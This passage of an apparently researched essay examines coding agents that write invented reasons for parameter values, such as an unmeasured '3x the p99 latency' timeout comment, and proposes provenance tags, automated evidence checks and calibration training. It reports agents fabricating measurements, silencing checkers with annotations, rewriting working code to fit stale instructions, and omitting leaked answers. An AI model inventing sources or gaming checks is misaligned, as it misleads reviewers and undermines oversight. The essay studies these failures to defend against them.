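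Schutz and colleagues also measured the students' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The readings suggested that students cared less about the outcome when they used the agent, but that their mental effort was no lower. If so, delegating the work didn't free up effort for checking it. But the signals were noisy and the group was small, so the researchers describe these differences without testing them statistically.

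People also understand code less well when a model has written it for them. In an experiment led from the University of Rostock, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to solve one short programming task alone and another with a chat model (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). They then planted errors in both solutions and in a third that the participant had never seen. Some errors changed a number by one, and others reversed a condition or swapped a plus for a minus.

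| Code | Errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chat model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chat model cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14 and a half. Participants don't seem to have spent the saved time on checking, because screen recordings show no obvious difference in how they tested the two solutions. Ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". Passing tests are almost no evidence that a timeout value is right.

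A reviewer who opens an agent's pull request is usually checking code they have never seen. Reviewing parameters is also harder than the task in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, because reviewers aren't told what the timeout should be, whereas participants were shown a description of what each program should do. The experiment covered errors in code, and it is unknown whether people would miss false comments at similar rates.

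Surveys suggest that reviewers also have more to read, though all three cited here come from companies that sell tools for managing software work. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that JetBrains, which makes a system for building and testing code automatically, found that teams using AI complain that the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to judge. Teams also have trouble tracking which changes an AI made. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that LocalStack, whose product lets developers test cloud software on their own machines, found that testing AI-written code adds to developers' workload. *GitLab study reveals AI code generation is outpacing controls* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitLab, which sells a platform for reviewing and releasing code, found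 that AI moves bottlenecks to later stages of the work.

None of these articles gives a figure for how much slower reviews have become. But by the earlier calculation, checking every reason in five such pull requests waiting for review would take 1,000 minutes, more than two working days.

### Do AI reviewers do better?

Some teams already use AI to review code, and an AI reviewer could check 20 reasons without getting bored or falling behind on other work. But it can also make unsupported claims.

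In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI reviewer at the software company Atlassian. They ran it with three models on 97 of the company's pull requests, which produced 143 review comments. Human annotators found that 32 of the comments (22%) made at least one claim that the changed lines did not support. The researchers illustrate this with a comment that warns of an attack through database queries, although the change contains no query and only alters how the program waits for a reply.

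Another model can catch many of these unsupported comments. The best version of the HalluJudge detector had Gemini 3 argue for and against each comment before deciding whether it was supported. It scored 0.85 for both precision (the share of flagged comments that were unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported comments that were flagged). A simpler prompt did almost as well, at about $0.009 per comment.

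Developers' ratings were a poor guide to which comments had support. In daily use, developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 of 557 comments, or 66%. Among comments that the detector judged to be supported, the share was between 67% and 72%, depending on the model and prompt. That is only slightly above the overall rate, though Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call it good alignment. Either the detector misjudged many of these comments, or developers liked unsupported comments nearly as much as supported ones.

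HalluJudge tests the comments AI reviewers write, not whether they detect false reasons in the code they review. Its detector would not transfer well to that task, because it compares each claim only with the changed lines. Those lines don't include a latency log, so the detector would flag "3x the p99 latency" as unsupported even if the agent had measured it. An AI reviewer that sees only the pull request can't tell an honest comment from an invented one any better than a person can. It may also accept claims too readily, like the models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* that overlooked impossible statistics.

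An AI reviewer with the agent's session transcript could search it for the measurement itself. Yang and colleagues' detector, which had such records, caught most unsupported claims. At HalluJudge's price, judging 20 reasons would cost about 18 cents. Searching a long transcript would cost more, but probably far less than 200 minutes of an engineer's time. Access is the harder problem, because a pull request doesn't normally include the transcript.

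## What does a false reason do once the code is merged?

After the merge, the next engineer to open the file usually has only the parameter's value and the comment explaining it. Whether a false comment does harm depends on who reads it and what they are trying to decide.

### A year with the timeout comment

Suppose the shop merges the 30-second timeout in January with the comment "3x the p99 latency of the payment API". Nobody has measured the latency, and the real p99 is 1 second.

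In February, the payment company's servers stop replying. The shop makes 20 payment calls a second and each waits the full 30 seconds, so up to 600 calls could be waiting at once. The shop's server can hold only 200 connections, which fill up in 10 seconds, and then customers can't even browse. With a 3-second timeout, only 60 calls would have been waiting. Afterwards, an engineer considers a shorter timeout but concludes from the comment that one payment in a hundred takes more than 10 seconds. So the engineer leaves the timeout alone and doubles the number of connections, which would delay the next failure by 10 seconds.

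In September, a colleague sees the real p99 on a new dashboard and applies the rule in the comment, cutting the timeout to 3 seconds. That fixes the February problem. But the same setting covers a nightly job that fetches lists of refunds from the payment company, and those calls take about 20 seconds each. The job makes only 50 of the 200,000 calls a day, too few to affect the p99. All 50 now fail, because the old timeout had been long enough for them only by luck and the new one is too short.

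A real measurement wouldn't have protected the refund job, because the formula would still have left it out. The invented comment did harm by supplying that formula. If it had read "round number, not measured", the colleague would have had nothing to recalculate and more reason to check what else used the timeout. The comment is now accurate, because the colleague did calculate the 3 seconds as three times the p99.

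The agent also put a comment of this kind beside the 30-second timeout for a delivery company's API. That API's p99 latency happens to be about 9 seconds, so the timeout works well, nobody has a reason to change it, and the false comment does no harm.

So a false reason does harm when someone relies on it to keep or choose a value that doesn't suit everything using the setting. Other evidence can prevent this. In February, a few minutes with the logs would have shown that payments were fast. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of errors in AI systems' memories, found that planting a false value in memory raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else pointed to the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. This gives just a rough idea of how much such evidence matters, since the test used only 20 scenes and didn't involve code.

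### Comments that disagree with code

Most research on misleading comments concerns comments that misdescribe what the code does. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues, 2024) reviews the older work. In 2007, Tan and colleagues searched four large programs, including Linux and Mozilla, for comments about locks and function calls that contradicted the code. They found 60; the code was wrong in 33 cases and the comment in 27. Two outdated comments in Mozilla had led to new bugs in later versions. In 2012, Ibrahim and colleagues showed that data on how developers updated comments improved predictions of future bugs in three projects.

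Radmanesh and colleagues studied eight Apache projects. They worked back from bug fixes to the changes that had introduced the bugs, and had GPT-3.5 check whether the comments on recently edited code still matched it. Over a one-week window, the odds that a change introduced a bug were 1.52 times as high when the comment didn't match. The sample had similar numbers of buggy and other changes, and 60% of the mismatched records involved a bug, compared with 50% of the rest. Over two weeks the odds ratio was only 1.14, and in one of the eight projects the one-week relationship ran the other way. Hurried work could produce both stale comments and bugs, so these figures don't show that the comments caused the bugs.

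None of these methods would flag the invented p99, because a timeout of 30 doesn't contradict it. The studies show that false text in code tends to accompany defects, but they don't cover false reasons that fit the code.

### When the next reader is an agent

The next reader of merged code is now often another coding agent. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tests how models weigh documentation against code. It uses 456 methods (small units of a program) from 25 Java systems, each with its documentation, its signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output) and the start of a test. The researchers planted faults, from obvious to subtle, in the documentation, the code or both, and left everything else unchanged.

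Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, scored the quality of each part, reported contradictions, and ranked the parts by reliability. The prompt didn't identify the part with the planted fault, and it included an instruction to treat no part as authoritative. The models produced 22,339 usable responses.

The models detected 67% to 94% of the documentation faults. They were much worse at noticing faulty code beside sound documentation, where detection was 21 to 43 percentage points lower than when both were faulty. Some models also raised many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a contradiction in 39% of the unaltered methods, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. Subtracting each model's false alarm rate leaves detection at 55 to 77 points for documentation faults and 14 to 43 points for code faults. None of the models reliably ranked faulty code below the sound parts, and for six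 of the seven, stated confidence was a weak indicator of whether they had caught the problem.

Suppose someone mistypes the timeout as 300 while the comment still reads "3x the p99 latency (10 s)". Only the number is wrong, and these models missed that kind of error most. The original invented comment agrees with the code, so there is no contradiction to find. The prompt in this test also asked the models to look for problems, whereas an agent adding a feature usually has no such instruction.

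A model may follow a false comment even after interpreting the code correctly. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly worked out what a short program would return and then gave the answer implied by a false comment.

Agents also copy existing choices. In *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four agents extended a small web application in which either of two implementations would work, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option in each pair. When all the existing code used the other option and the task said to follow existing conventions, they switched in 359 of 360 trials. When three examples appeared in files for the same kind of record, agents followed them in 96% of trials, compared with only 4% when the three examples were in files for a neighboring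 kind.

The study didn't test numbers, but a new refund feature written next to the payment code would probably get a 30-second timeout too. The shop would then have two matching timeouts, and an engineer could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

### From comment to memory file

A claim can also spread through the text that agents reuse. Many agents read an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session, and some use memory software that extracts facts from past conversations.

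Suppose the first agent had been fairly candid and written "30 s, probably about 3x the p99, not checked". A later design document might shorten this to "The payment timeout is three times the p99 latency". An agent summarizing that document could divide 30 by 3 and save "Payment API p99: 10 s" in its memory file. Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the last reports a measurement that nobody made. Another agent could then use that figure to set a timeout and honestly cite the memory file in its comment. The comment would be faithful but unsupported, like the one based on the wrong log, and a reviewer who checks only the memory file would think it is fine.

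Kwon has measured how qualifications like "not checked" get lost. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) found that, in one set of memory entries, 55% of those based on conversational hearsay had lost the claim's source or its uncertainty, compared with 7% of those based on business email. In *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to compress eight notes into 25 words. When the doubt in a note was in brackets, the model kept the doubt 21% of the time, stored the claim as plain fact 28% of the time, and otherwise dropped the claim. Moving the doubt to a labeled field cut the plain-fact share to 11%.

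Dropping the hedge from a recorded claim affects later decisions. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested five models on access requests from someone called Alice, whom their memory falsely described as an administrator. When the memory stated this flatly, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it said she was "probably" an administrator, the rate was between 0% and 40%. Attributing the flat claim to a user made little difference to four of the models.

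Kwon also tested a claim that had once been true. Alice was an administrator early on, but lost the role in a session that the memory software never saw. Both products tested, mem0 and LangMem, kept the old claim as a plain fact, and an agent using it granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A correctly measured p99 could likewise go stale after the payment company changed its servers. In a separate test, three models that could check the memory against a staff directory made no wrong grants. These were a few constructed scenarios, but the result fits *MemDoctor*'s finding that a false memory does much less harm when other evidence is available.

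Coding agents give a claim more authority once it is in an instruction file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention while the code used another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to fit the file, and 17 of those runs broke the project's original tests.

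Xu and Wu attribute this to models receiving the file as an instruction but code as tool output, which models learn in training to rank lower. If they are right, models will give "Payment API p99: 10 s" more weight in CLAUDE.md than they did in a comment. A wrong rule can also be worse than none. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a test in which agents chose the better of two coding practices every time with a correct written standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with an outdated one.

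In Xu and Wu's experiment, adding one sentence that gave existing code priority over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. That sentence wouldn't help with an invented p99, because nothing in the code contradicts the figure.

### Do agents correct their own notes?

Agents sometimes correct a mistake left by an earlier agent, but they repeat it more often. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, set up chains of eight agents in small puzzle worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. With one OpenAI model, the next note repeated a false statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. With another, the figures were 49% and 20%. False statements made up only 4% to 6% of the facts in later notes.

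Much more was lost because each agent wrote its note from the previous one. In the worlds where passing notes lost the most performance, agents recovered 70% and 82% of that loss when they could consult the full record of earlier rounds before writing. For the payment API, this would mean writing each new summary from the latency log instead of from the last summary.

Deleting a false note may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle called error reproduction, in which a mistaken rule shapes what an agent does and the agent later derives the same rule from the record of its own actions. An agent that finds 30 seconds throughout the shop's code could similarly conclude that payments are slow, even after someone deletes the comment. In all four comparisons, agents that discarded such rules after each task did better than agents that stored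 them, by 3 to 28 percentage points. That supports discarding the rules, but the evidence for the cycle itself is only a correlation between flawed older rules and flawed newer ones.

Agents may also work around a false line without fixing it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and ran two models 732 times with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One was to run tests from a folder that had since moved. Agents tried the old location in 78 of 80 runs, and in 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs the first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none corrected the instruction. A team that looks only at whether tasks succeed wouldn't learn that the line was wrong, and later sessions would keep trying the old location.

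### Don't people write false reasons too?

People also invent reasons for parameters, as Parnas and Clements' engineer found when he asked how a constant had been derived. An invented p99 from a colleague would have misled the engineer in February just as much. True reasons also go out of date, whoever wrote them. Nobody seems to have counted invented reasons for parameters in human-written code either, so we don't know whether a comment from an agent deserves less trust than one from a person.

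Even if agents invent reasons less often than people do, they can do more damage in total because they write so much. In a hypothetical year, people might write 500 reasons and invent 2% of them, adding 10 false reasons to the code, while agents write 10,000 and invent 0.5%, adding 50. People also often write no reason at all. In three older projects that Radmanesh and colleagues mention, developers barely commented newly added code. When a value such as 30 has no comment, readers can see that its reason is unrecorded, and an agent that fills every such gap removes that warning.

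People also vary the tone of their comments, sometimes citing a log and sometimes admitting "no idea why, but it works". Agents can write candidly too, but practitioners in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) complained that parts of an agent's change look the same even when they deserve very different levels of confidence. They said the agent writes like a person who is very sure of the solution.

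A colleague can ask a human author about a number and may hear "I guessed", if the author still works there and remembers. A new agent session has only the files, so it has to infer a reason like any other reader. The same practitioners reported that an agent can completely reverse its position when challenged, so a retraction is weak evidence too. But if the team kept the transcript of the original session, an agent's claim can be easier to check than a person's, because human engineers rarely leave such a detailed record.

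## How could code record where a value came from?

A session transcript usually shows whether an agent took a measurement, but it doesn't normally stay with the code. A provenance tag is a structured note, stored with a parameter, that records where the value came from. Because the tag has fixed fields, software can read it and check some of the information in it, which is much harder with an ordinary comment.

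### A scheme with six tags

The six tags below are an illustration, not an existing standard.

| Tag | Where the value came from | What the tag must point to |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A user or a requirement set it | The user's message or the requirement's number |
| Measured | Someone observed it | The log or command output, with its date and conditions |
| Derived | Someone calculated it from other values | The formula, with a tag for each input |
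| Default | Someone copied it from a library, tool or standard | The documentation, with its version |
| Convention | It follows the team's usual practice | The written guideline or the existing code |
| Arbitrary | Nobody had a specific reason for it | Nothing, but the tag gives the acceptable range and whether anyone has checked it |

A default needs a version because defaults change, as TCP's starting value did when it fell from 3 seconds to 1.

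The next engineer will use the range in an "arbitrary" tag to judge how far they can move the value without investigating. An agent that has seen no latency data has no basis for claiming that anything from 10 to 60 seconds would work, so it should write "range not checked".

In the honest version of the timeout example, the tag might be:

```
PAYMENT_TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 30
# source: derived, 3 * p99
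# p99:    measured, 10 s, payment-api.log, 1-7 January, 200,000 calls a day
# 3:      arbitrary, range not checked
```

The comment "3x the p99 latency" makes the timeout look fully explained. The latency figure of 10 comes from the log, but the multiplier of 3 needs a source too.

In the fabricated version, nobody measured anything, and the honest tag is shorter:

```
PAYMENT_TIMEOUT_SECONDS = 30
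# source: arbitrary, range not checked
```

This tag would have left the engineer free to shorten the timeout after the February outage.

### Who wrote the line

Much of the recent work on tracing AI-written code records who wrote a line but not why. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of the Cursor coding tool, lets any tool record which lines came from a person, an AI system or both. A record can also name the model and link to the conversation behind the lines. The specification has no field for why a line was written, though companies can add their own fields. The link is optional, so a valid record can contain little more than a file name, a date, a range of lines and the label "ai". Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), a short assessment by the technology consultancy, reports early interest from teams that need to trace AI-written code.

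The Linux kernel project tried a simpler label in 2026. Contributors who used an AI tool had to add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message, naming the tool and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", because the names gave companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested listing what the model had helped with, such as design or tests. Layton, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the rule, arguing that many contributors didn't follow it and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information.

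Layton's view seems to have won. In October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that only about 10% of 18,533 changes in a new kernel version had the label, although AI use was probably much wider. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that maintainers had decided to drop the rule, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide no longer includes it.

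According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and they agreed that this information could go in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the changelog. An engineer who later reads only the code and changelog would miss it.

A provenance tag is more clearly useful than "Assisted-by" because it helps an engineer decide when to change a value. But it would be just as incomplete if contributors had to remember to add it.

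PROV, a general model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can record both who wrote a value and where it came from. It describes how something was produced using entities (such as a file), activities (such as a calculation) and agents (such as a person or a program). One relation can attribute the timeout to the coding agent, and another can record that the timeout was derived from the latency log. A team could write most of the six tags in this vocabulary. But PROV has no check that the statements are true, so a coding agent could just as easily use it to cite a log that nobody opened.

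### Why the value was chosen

Software teams have long written down the reasons for their largest decisions. An architecture decision record, a format Michael Nygard popularized in 2011, is a short document that gives the context of a decision, the choice and its consequences. A team might write one for its choice of database, but probably not for a timeout. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) points out that these records leave out details such as a module's retry logic. They also often go out of date because they are separate from the code.

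Stetsenko proposes putting the reasons in commit messages instead, as labeled lines that software can search. The labels include Constraint, Rejected (for alternatives and why they failed), Confidence, Tested and Not-tested. For the timeout, "Not-tested: payment API latency" would be a useful warning.

Ordinary commit messages contain little information about where a value came from. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined messages explaining how developers had adapted reusable instructions for agents. About 76% stated a goal, such as adding a feature, while only 22% cited a requirement.

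In Stetsenko's scheme, the agent fills in the labels, so "Confidence: high" is only as reliable as the agent's judgment. Stetsenko concedes that the format "does not solve the trust problem", though it makes the agent's claims easier to audit.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has a model list the choices in a program that the user's request left open. Each entry describes the choice, gives alternatives and identifies the lines of code involved. A choice counts only if some alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. In 180 small tasks, averaging about 11 lines of code, GPT-4o identified 676 such choices, or 3.8 per task. A method that read only the comments recovered 18% of these choices, even under lenient scoring.

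Models are only moderately good at finding these choices. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 out of 1 for naming the right category, such as error handling, but 0.66 for identifying the same choice as the reference list.

Wu's entries also have a field for why the model made each choice. A model fills this in after the code is finished, using only the request and the code. It has no latency log, so its reason for a 30-second timeout would be a guess. The suggested alternatives are more useful, because a model can propose 10 or 60 seconds without access to the agent's reason for writing 30.

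*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that links each AI-written line to the conversation that led to it. An engineer who clicks on the timeout sees the prompts used to plan the change, the prompt that produced it, and the agent's replies. The program can also turn the conversation into a decision record. It fills in the context, the options the agent offered and the developer's choice, but leaves the reasons and consequences for the developer to write.

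This avoids adding more AI-written reasons, but the developer may not know why the agent chose 30 either. The saved conversation may not help, because it contains the prompts, replies and code changes but not the output of the agent's commands. It could include the agent's claim about the p99 but not the log that would confirm or refute it.

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), the agent asks the programmer to make decisions and links each decision to a specification of how the code should behave. A timeout chosen this way would qualify for the "specified" tag. But a programmer who had to answer 68 questions about fallback numbers would probably start accepting whatever the agent suggested.

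### Traceability in safety standards

Aviation has stricter rules about unexplained values. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, engineers trace software requirements to requirements for the whole system. A requirement is "derived" if it doesn't trace directly to a higher-level requirement or if it goes beyond one. Engineers must record why each derived requirement exists and report it to the people who assess the system's safety.

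A requirement for a 30-second timeout would be "derived" in this sense if no system requirement called for it, even if someone picked the number arbitrarily. In the six-tag scheme, by contrast, "derived" means someone calculated the value.

ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, requires links from each safety requirement to its source and to the lower-level requirements that carry it out. It also requires a statement of the valid values and intended use of calibration data, the values that engineers adjust to tune a vehicle's software. The valid values play much the same role as the range in an arbitrary tag.

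The most useful idea for ordinary software is the aviation rule about reporting unexplained requirements to someone who might object. The online shop could send every payment setting tagged as arbitrary to the engineer responsible for outages. But neither standard can guarantee that the reason an engineer writes down is the one that led to the value.

### Checking a justification against the program

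Xu, Feng and colleagues argue in *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* (August 2025) that AI systems should explain their code in language non-experts can follow, and that software should verify the explanations. They propose linking each part of a justification to specific parts of the program, using techniques that estimate what influenced the model. The software would then express the model's reasoning as formal rules and compare them with what the program does.

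In one example, a website should accept only .png files as profile pictures. The program checks the name of each uploaded file but saves the file even if the check fails. A model classifies the program as safe because of the check. A formal analysis finds the path by which the program saves a forbidden file, which contradicts the model's justification.

The same method could confirm that the 30-second timeout applies to every payment call, or that the program retries after the timeout expires. It couldn't confirm that the p99 is 10 seconds, because that is a fact about production traffic.

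Xu and colleagues want a justification to agree with the program and to reflect how the model reached its output. Comparing the justification with the program tests only for agreement. They also suggest rewarding models during training for mentioning the relevant constraint, such as the .png rule, but a model could learn to mention a constraint that did not influence its code. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

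*Abductive Vibe Coding* (2026) relies more on the user. It turns a model's rationale into a checklist and lets the user see which conclusions depend on a doubtful item. For example, one item could be "The p99 is 10 seconds", which an engineer would check against the log.

### What if the model invents the tag?

A model that can invent a reason for a number can also invent a tag giving its source. "Measured, 10 s, payment-api.log" is as easy to write as "3x the p99 latency" and looks more official. A strict rule could make fabrication more likely, because if a team's software rejects every number without a source, an agent that has no source must either leave the task unfinished or make one up.

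Experience with other coding rules is discouraging. *Codified-guidance-is-insufficient*, a note in the catalogue of AI-written code, describes a project that used an automatic checker to flag code that hides errors. A developer or an agent added 1,066 annotations telling the checker to ignore the flagged code, rather than fixing it. Another project had a written rule against silencing errors without an explanation, and the note reports 125 violations. The note concludes that automatic enforcement works better than written guidance, but the 1,066 annotations show that code can pass an automatic check without being fixed.

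A team can make invention harder by accepting a tag only if software can find what it points to. For the timeout, the software would:

1. find the cited log reading in the saved session and confirm that it came from a command the agent ran;
2. confirm that the reading gives a p99 of 10 seconds for the payment API;
3. confirm that the agent saw the reading before it wrote the timeout; and
4. calculate 3 × 10 and compare the result with the value in the code.

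This automates much of the evidence check. If any step fails, the software should change the tag to "arbitrary, range not checked" rather than ask the agent for a better reason, which would only encourage it to make up another.

The check needs a reliable record of the session. A draft schema by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) records who wrote the code and how the agent produced it, including its tool use, so a tag could point to a particular entry. The TRACE standard could help show that nobody altered the record later. It works like a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*.

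Having the agent's software write most of the tag would be safer still. That software runs every command, so it can copy the command, the time and the result directly from the session log. The model would only select the log entry it had used, so it could choose the wrong entry but couldn't create one. The software would have to do this during the session because saved states alone are generally not enough to reconstruct an agent's reasoning later, as *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues.

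*TraceCoder* (2026) applies a similar idea to repairs, storing the test failure that led to each revision of a piece of code. If a test failed with a 10-second timeout and the agent raised the timeout to 30 seconds, the record would show why the value had to increase but not why the agent chose 30.

Software can also detect missing evidence. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) used a prototype to analyze 45 real coding sessions. They estimate that 57.8% of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing code had no proof between the edit and the completion. A similar program could look for timeouts that an agent wrote without first reading any latency data.

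A tag can pass every check and still misstate where the value came from, because the agent may have written 30 out of habit and then picked the log entry as its source. Even if the agent opened the log only to have something to cite, the reviewer still gets a real measurement.

The honest option also has to be the easiest. "Arbitrary" should be the default, with no penalty in review and no explanation required. The range should be optional too, because an agent that is required to give a range may invent one.

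Agents might label every value arbitrary, including those they calculated. That would lose information but do less harm than falsely claiming a value was measured, because a reviewer could see which values still needed a source. A model's training will also affect how honestly it uses the label.

### Cost, clutter and age

Tagging every choice would clutter the code. Wu's average task has 3.8 choices, and a three-line tag for each would take up more lines than the program. A team could tag only the parameters that would do real damage if wrong, or store the tags outside the file. Albu and colleagues keep their records in a hidden part of Git, the system that stores the code's history, and developers in their focus group preferred to see the records in a separate tab. But a new agent session that opened only the code file would miss tags stored elsewhere, unless it was instructed where to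 look.

Pointers are useful only if the team keeps the logs, which can be large and sensitive. In a survey by Albu and colleagues, some people worried about storage, and others worried that companies would use the records to monitor developers. Khan and Kumar K S found strings resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. A team would have to remove such strings before sharing the logs.

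*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) notes that all code includes arbitrary design decisions, and that developers of existing projects may not have saved the prompts from their first AI-written changes. A team adding tags to such a project would need a seventh tag, "unknown", because an agent asked to tag the old values would otherwise have to guess where each came from.

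Tags also go out of date when the facts they cite change. This can happen even to a reason in a commit message, which Stetsenko argues can't drift from the code change it describes because Git stores the two together. Albu and colleagues' tool marks a decision record as superseded only when none of its lines remain in the code, so a record citing the old p99 would keep its "accepted" status after the payment company replaced its servers.

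A measured tag could instead store the query that produced the figure, so software could rerun it every month. If the p99 fell from 10 seconds to 2, the software would warn the team that the formula now gives 6 seconds. The software shouldn't change the timeout automatically, because the nightly refund job needs about 20 seconds per call. Recalculating the formula would also catch typing errors, such as 300 entered instead of 30, because the value would no longer equal 3 × 10.

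### Has anyone tested this?

No published trial appears to have tested whether provenance tags reduce invented reasons for parameter values. The closest evidence concerns whether developers like such records. Albu and colleagues asked 24 people whether a tool's groups of prompts and replies clearly represented a developer's intent, and 21 gave a rating of at least 4 out of 6. But they were judging screenshots and had not used the tool, and 19 had no more than two years of professional experience.

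Stetsenko proposes a six-month trial in which two teams work on the same project, one with structured commit messages and one with conventional ones. It would measure how often agents complete their tasks, how quickly they find correct solutions, and how often they suggest an approach the team has already rejected, but it would not measure whether the recorded reasons were true.

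## Can models learn to say that a choice was arbitrary?

A tag such as "arbitrary, range not checked" is useful only if the model applies it truthfully. A team can instruct the model to do this, and the model's developer can train it to. Published experiments suggest that training works better than instructions, though most of them involve answering questions rather than writing code.

### What instructions achieve

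A team might add "If you didn't measure a number, say so" to the prompt or to a guidance file such as CLAUDE.md. This instruction makes an honest comment more likely, but it gives the model no new information about why it wrote 30.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how much a similar request helps. They trained a small model to answer questions from eight paragraphs of text and state its confidence. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to guess, like an agent that has to set a timeout without a latency log.

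A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. After ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. Telling that model to analyze its uncertainty first reduced the gap to 34 points. The gap was only 3 points after training that rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training, 39 with the instruction and 21 after the training that rewarded both. Larger and newer models may respond better to such instructions.

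An Anthropic study tested ways to make 32 models more honest, each of which exhibited some form of dishonesty. Honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a research roundup on LessWrong.

A team should probably ask the model for the source of each parameter value rather than for its confidence in the value, because the model can check its session for a source. The team should also tell the model that "not measured" is a complete answer. These instructions may still fail. Mythos 5 was instructed to report leaked answers but did not mention them in about a quarter of episodes.

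### A training design

The following design is a construction from published parts, not a method that anyone has reported using on parameters.

1. Collect coding tasks that leave at least one value open. In some, a log or a requirement should determine the value. In others, the evidence is missing or irrelevant.
2. Let the agent work on each task, and save its state just before it writes the value.
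3. Label the choice by resampling and counterfactual tests. Set *y* = 0 if the value changes with a fact in the task. Set *y* = 1 if it doesn't and nearby values would work as well. Discard unclear cases.
4. After the task, ask the model in a separate message what the value was based on, and how likely it is that the choice was arbitrary. Call this probability *p*.
5. Subtract a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², known as the Brier score, from the reward for this report. Don't change the reward for the code.

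An agent still gets *y* = 1 when nearby values would work as well, even if it writes 30 in 98 of 100 runs regardless of what is in the log.

Labeling is the main expense. At the 50 cents per run assumed earlier, 100 unedited and 100 edited runs cost $100 per choice, or $100,000 for 1,000 choices. Using 20 runs of each kind reduces the total to $20,000, but more labels will be wrong. Continuing from the saved state should also cost less than a full run.

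### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose the model faces a group of choices that it can't tell apart, and 70% of them are arbitrary. Its average penalty depends on the probability it states.

| Stated *p* | Penalty if arbitrary | Penalty if not | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
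| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest answer, 0.7, has the lowest average. In general, if a share *q* of the choices are arbitrary, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The model can't change the second term by stating a different probability, and the first term is zero only when *p* = *q*.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

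Labeling errors change the probability that the model learns to state. If the tests mislabel a random 10% of these choices, 66% of them will be labeled "arbitrary" (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the model will learn to state 0.66 instead of 0.7.

### Can a model report what drove its choice?

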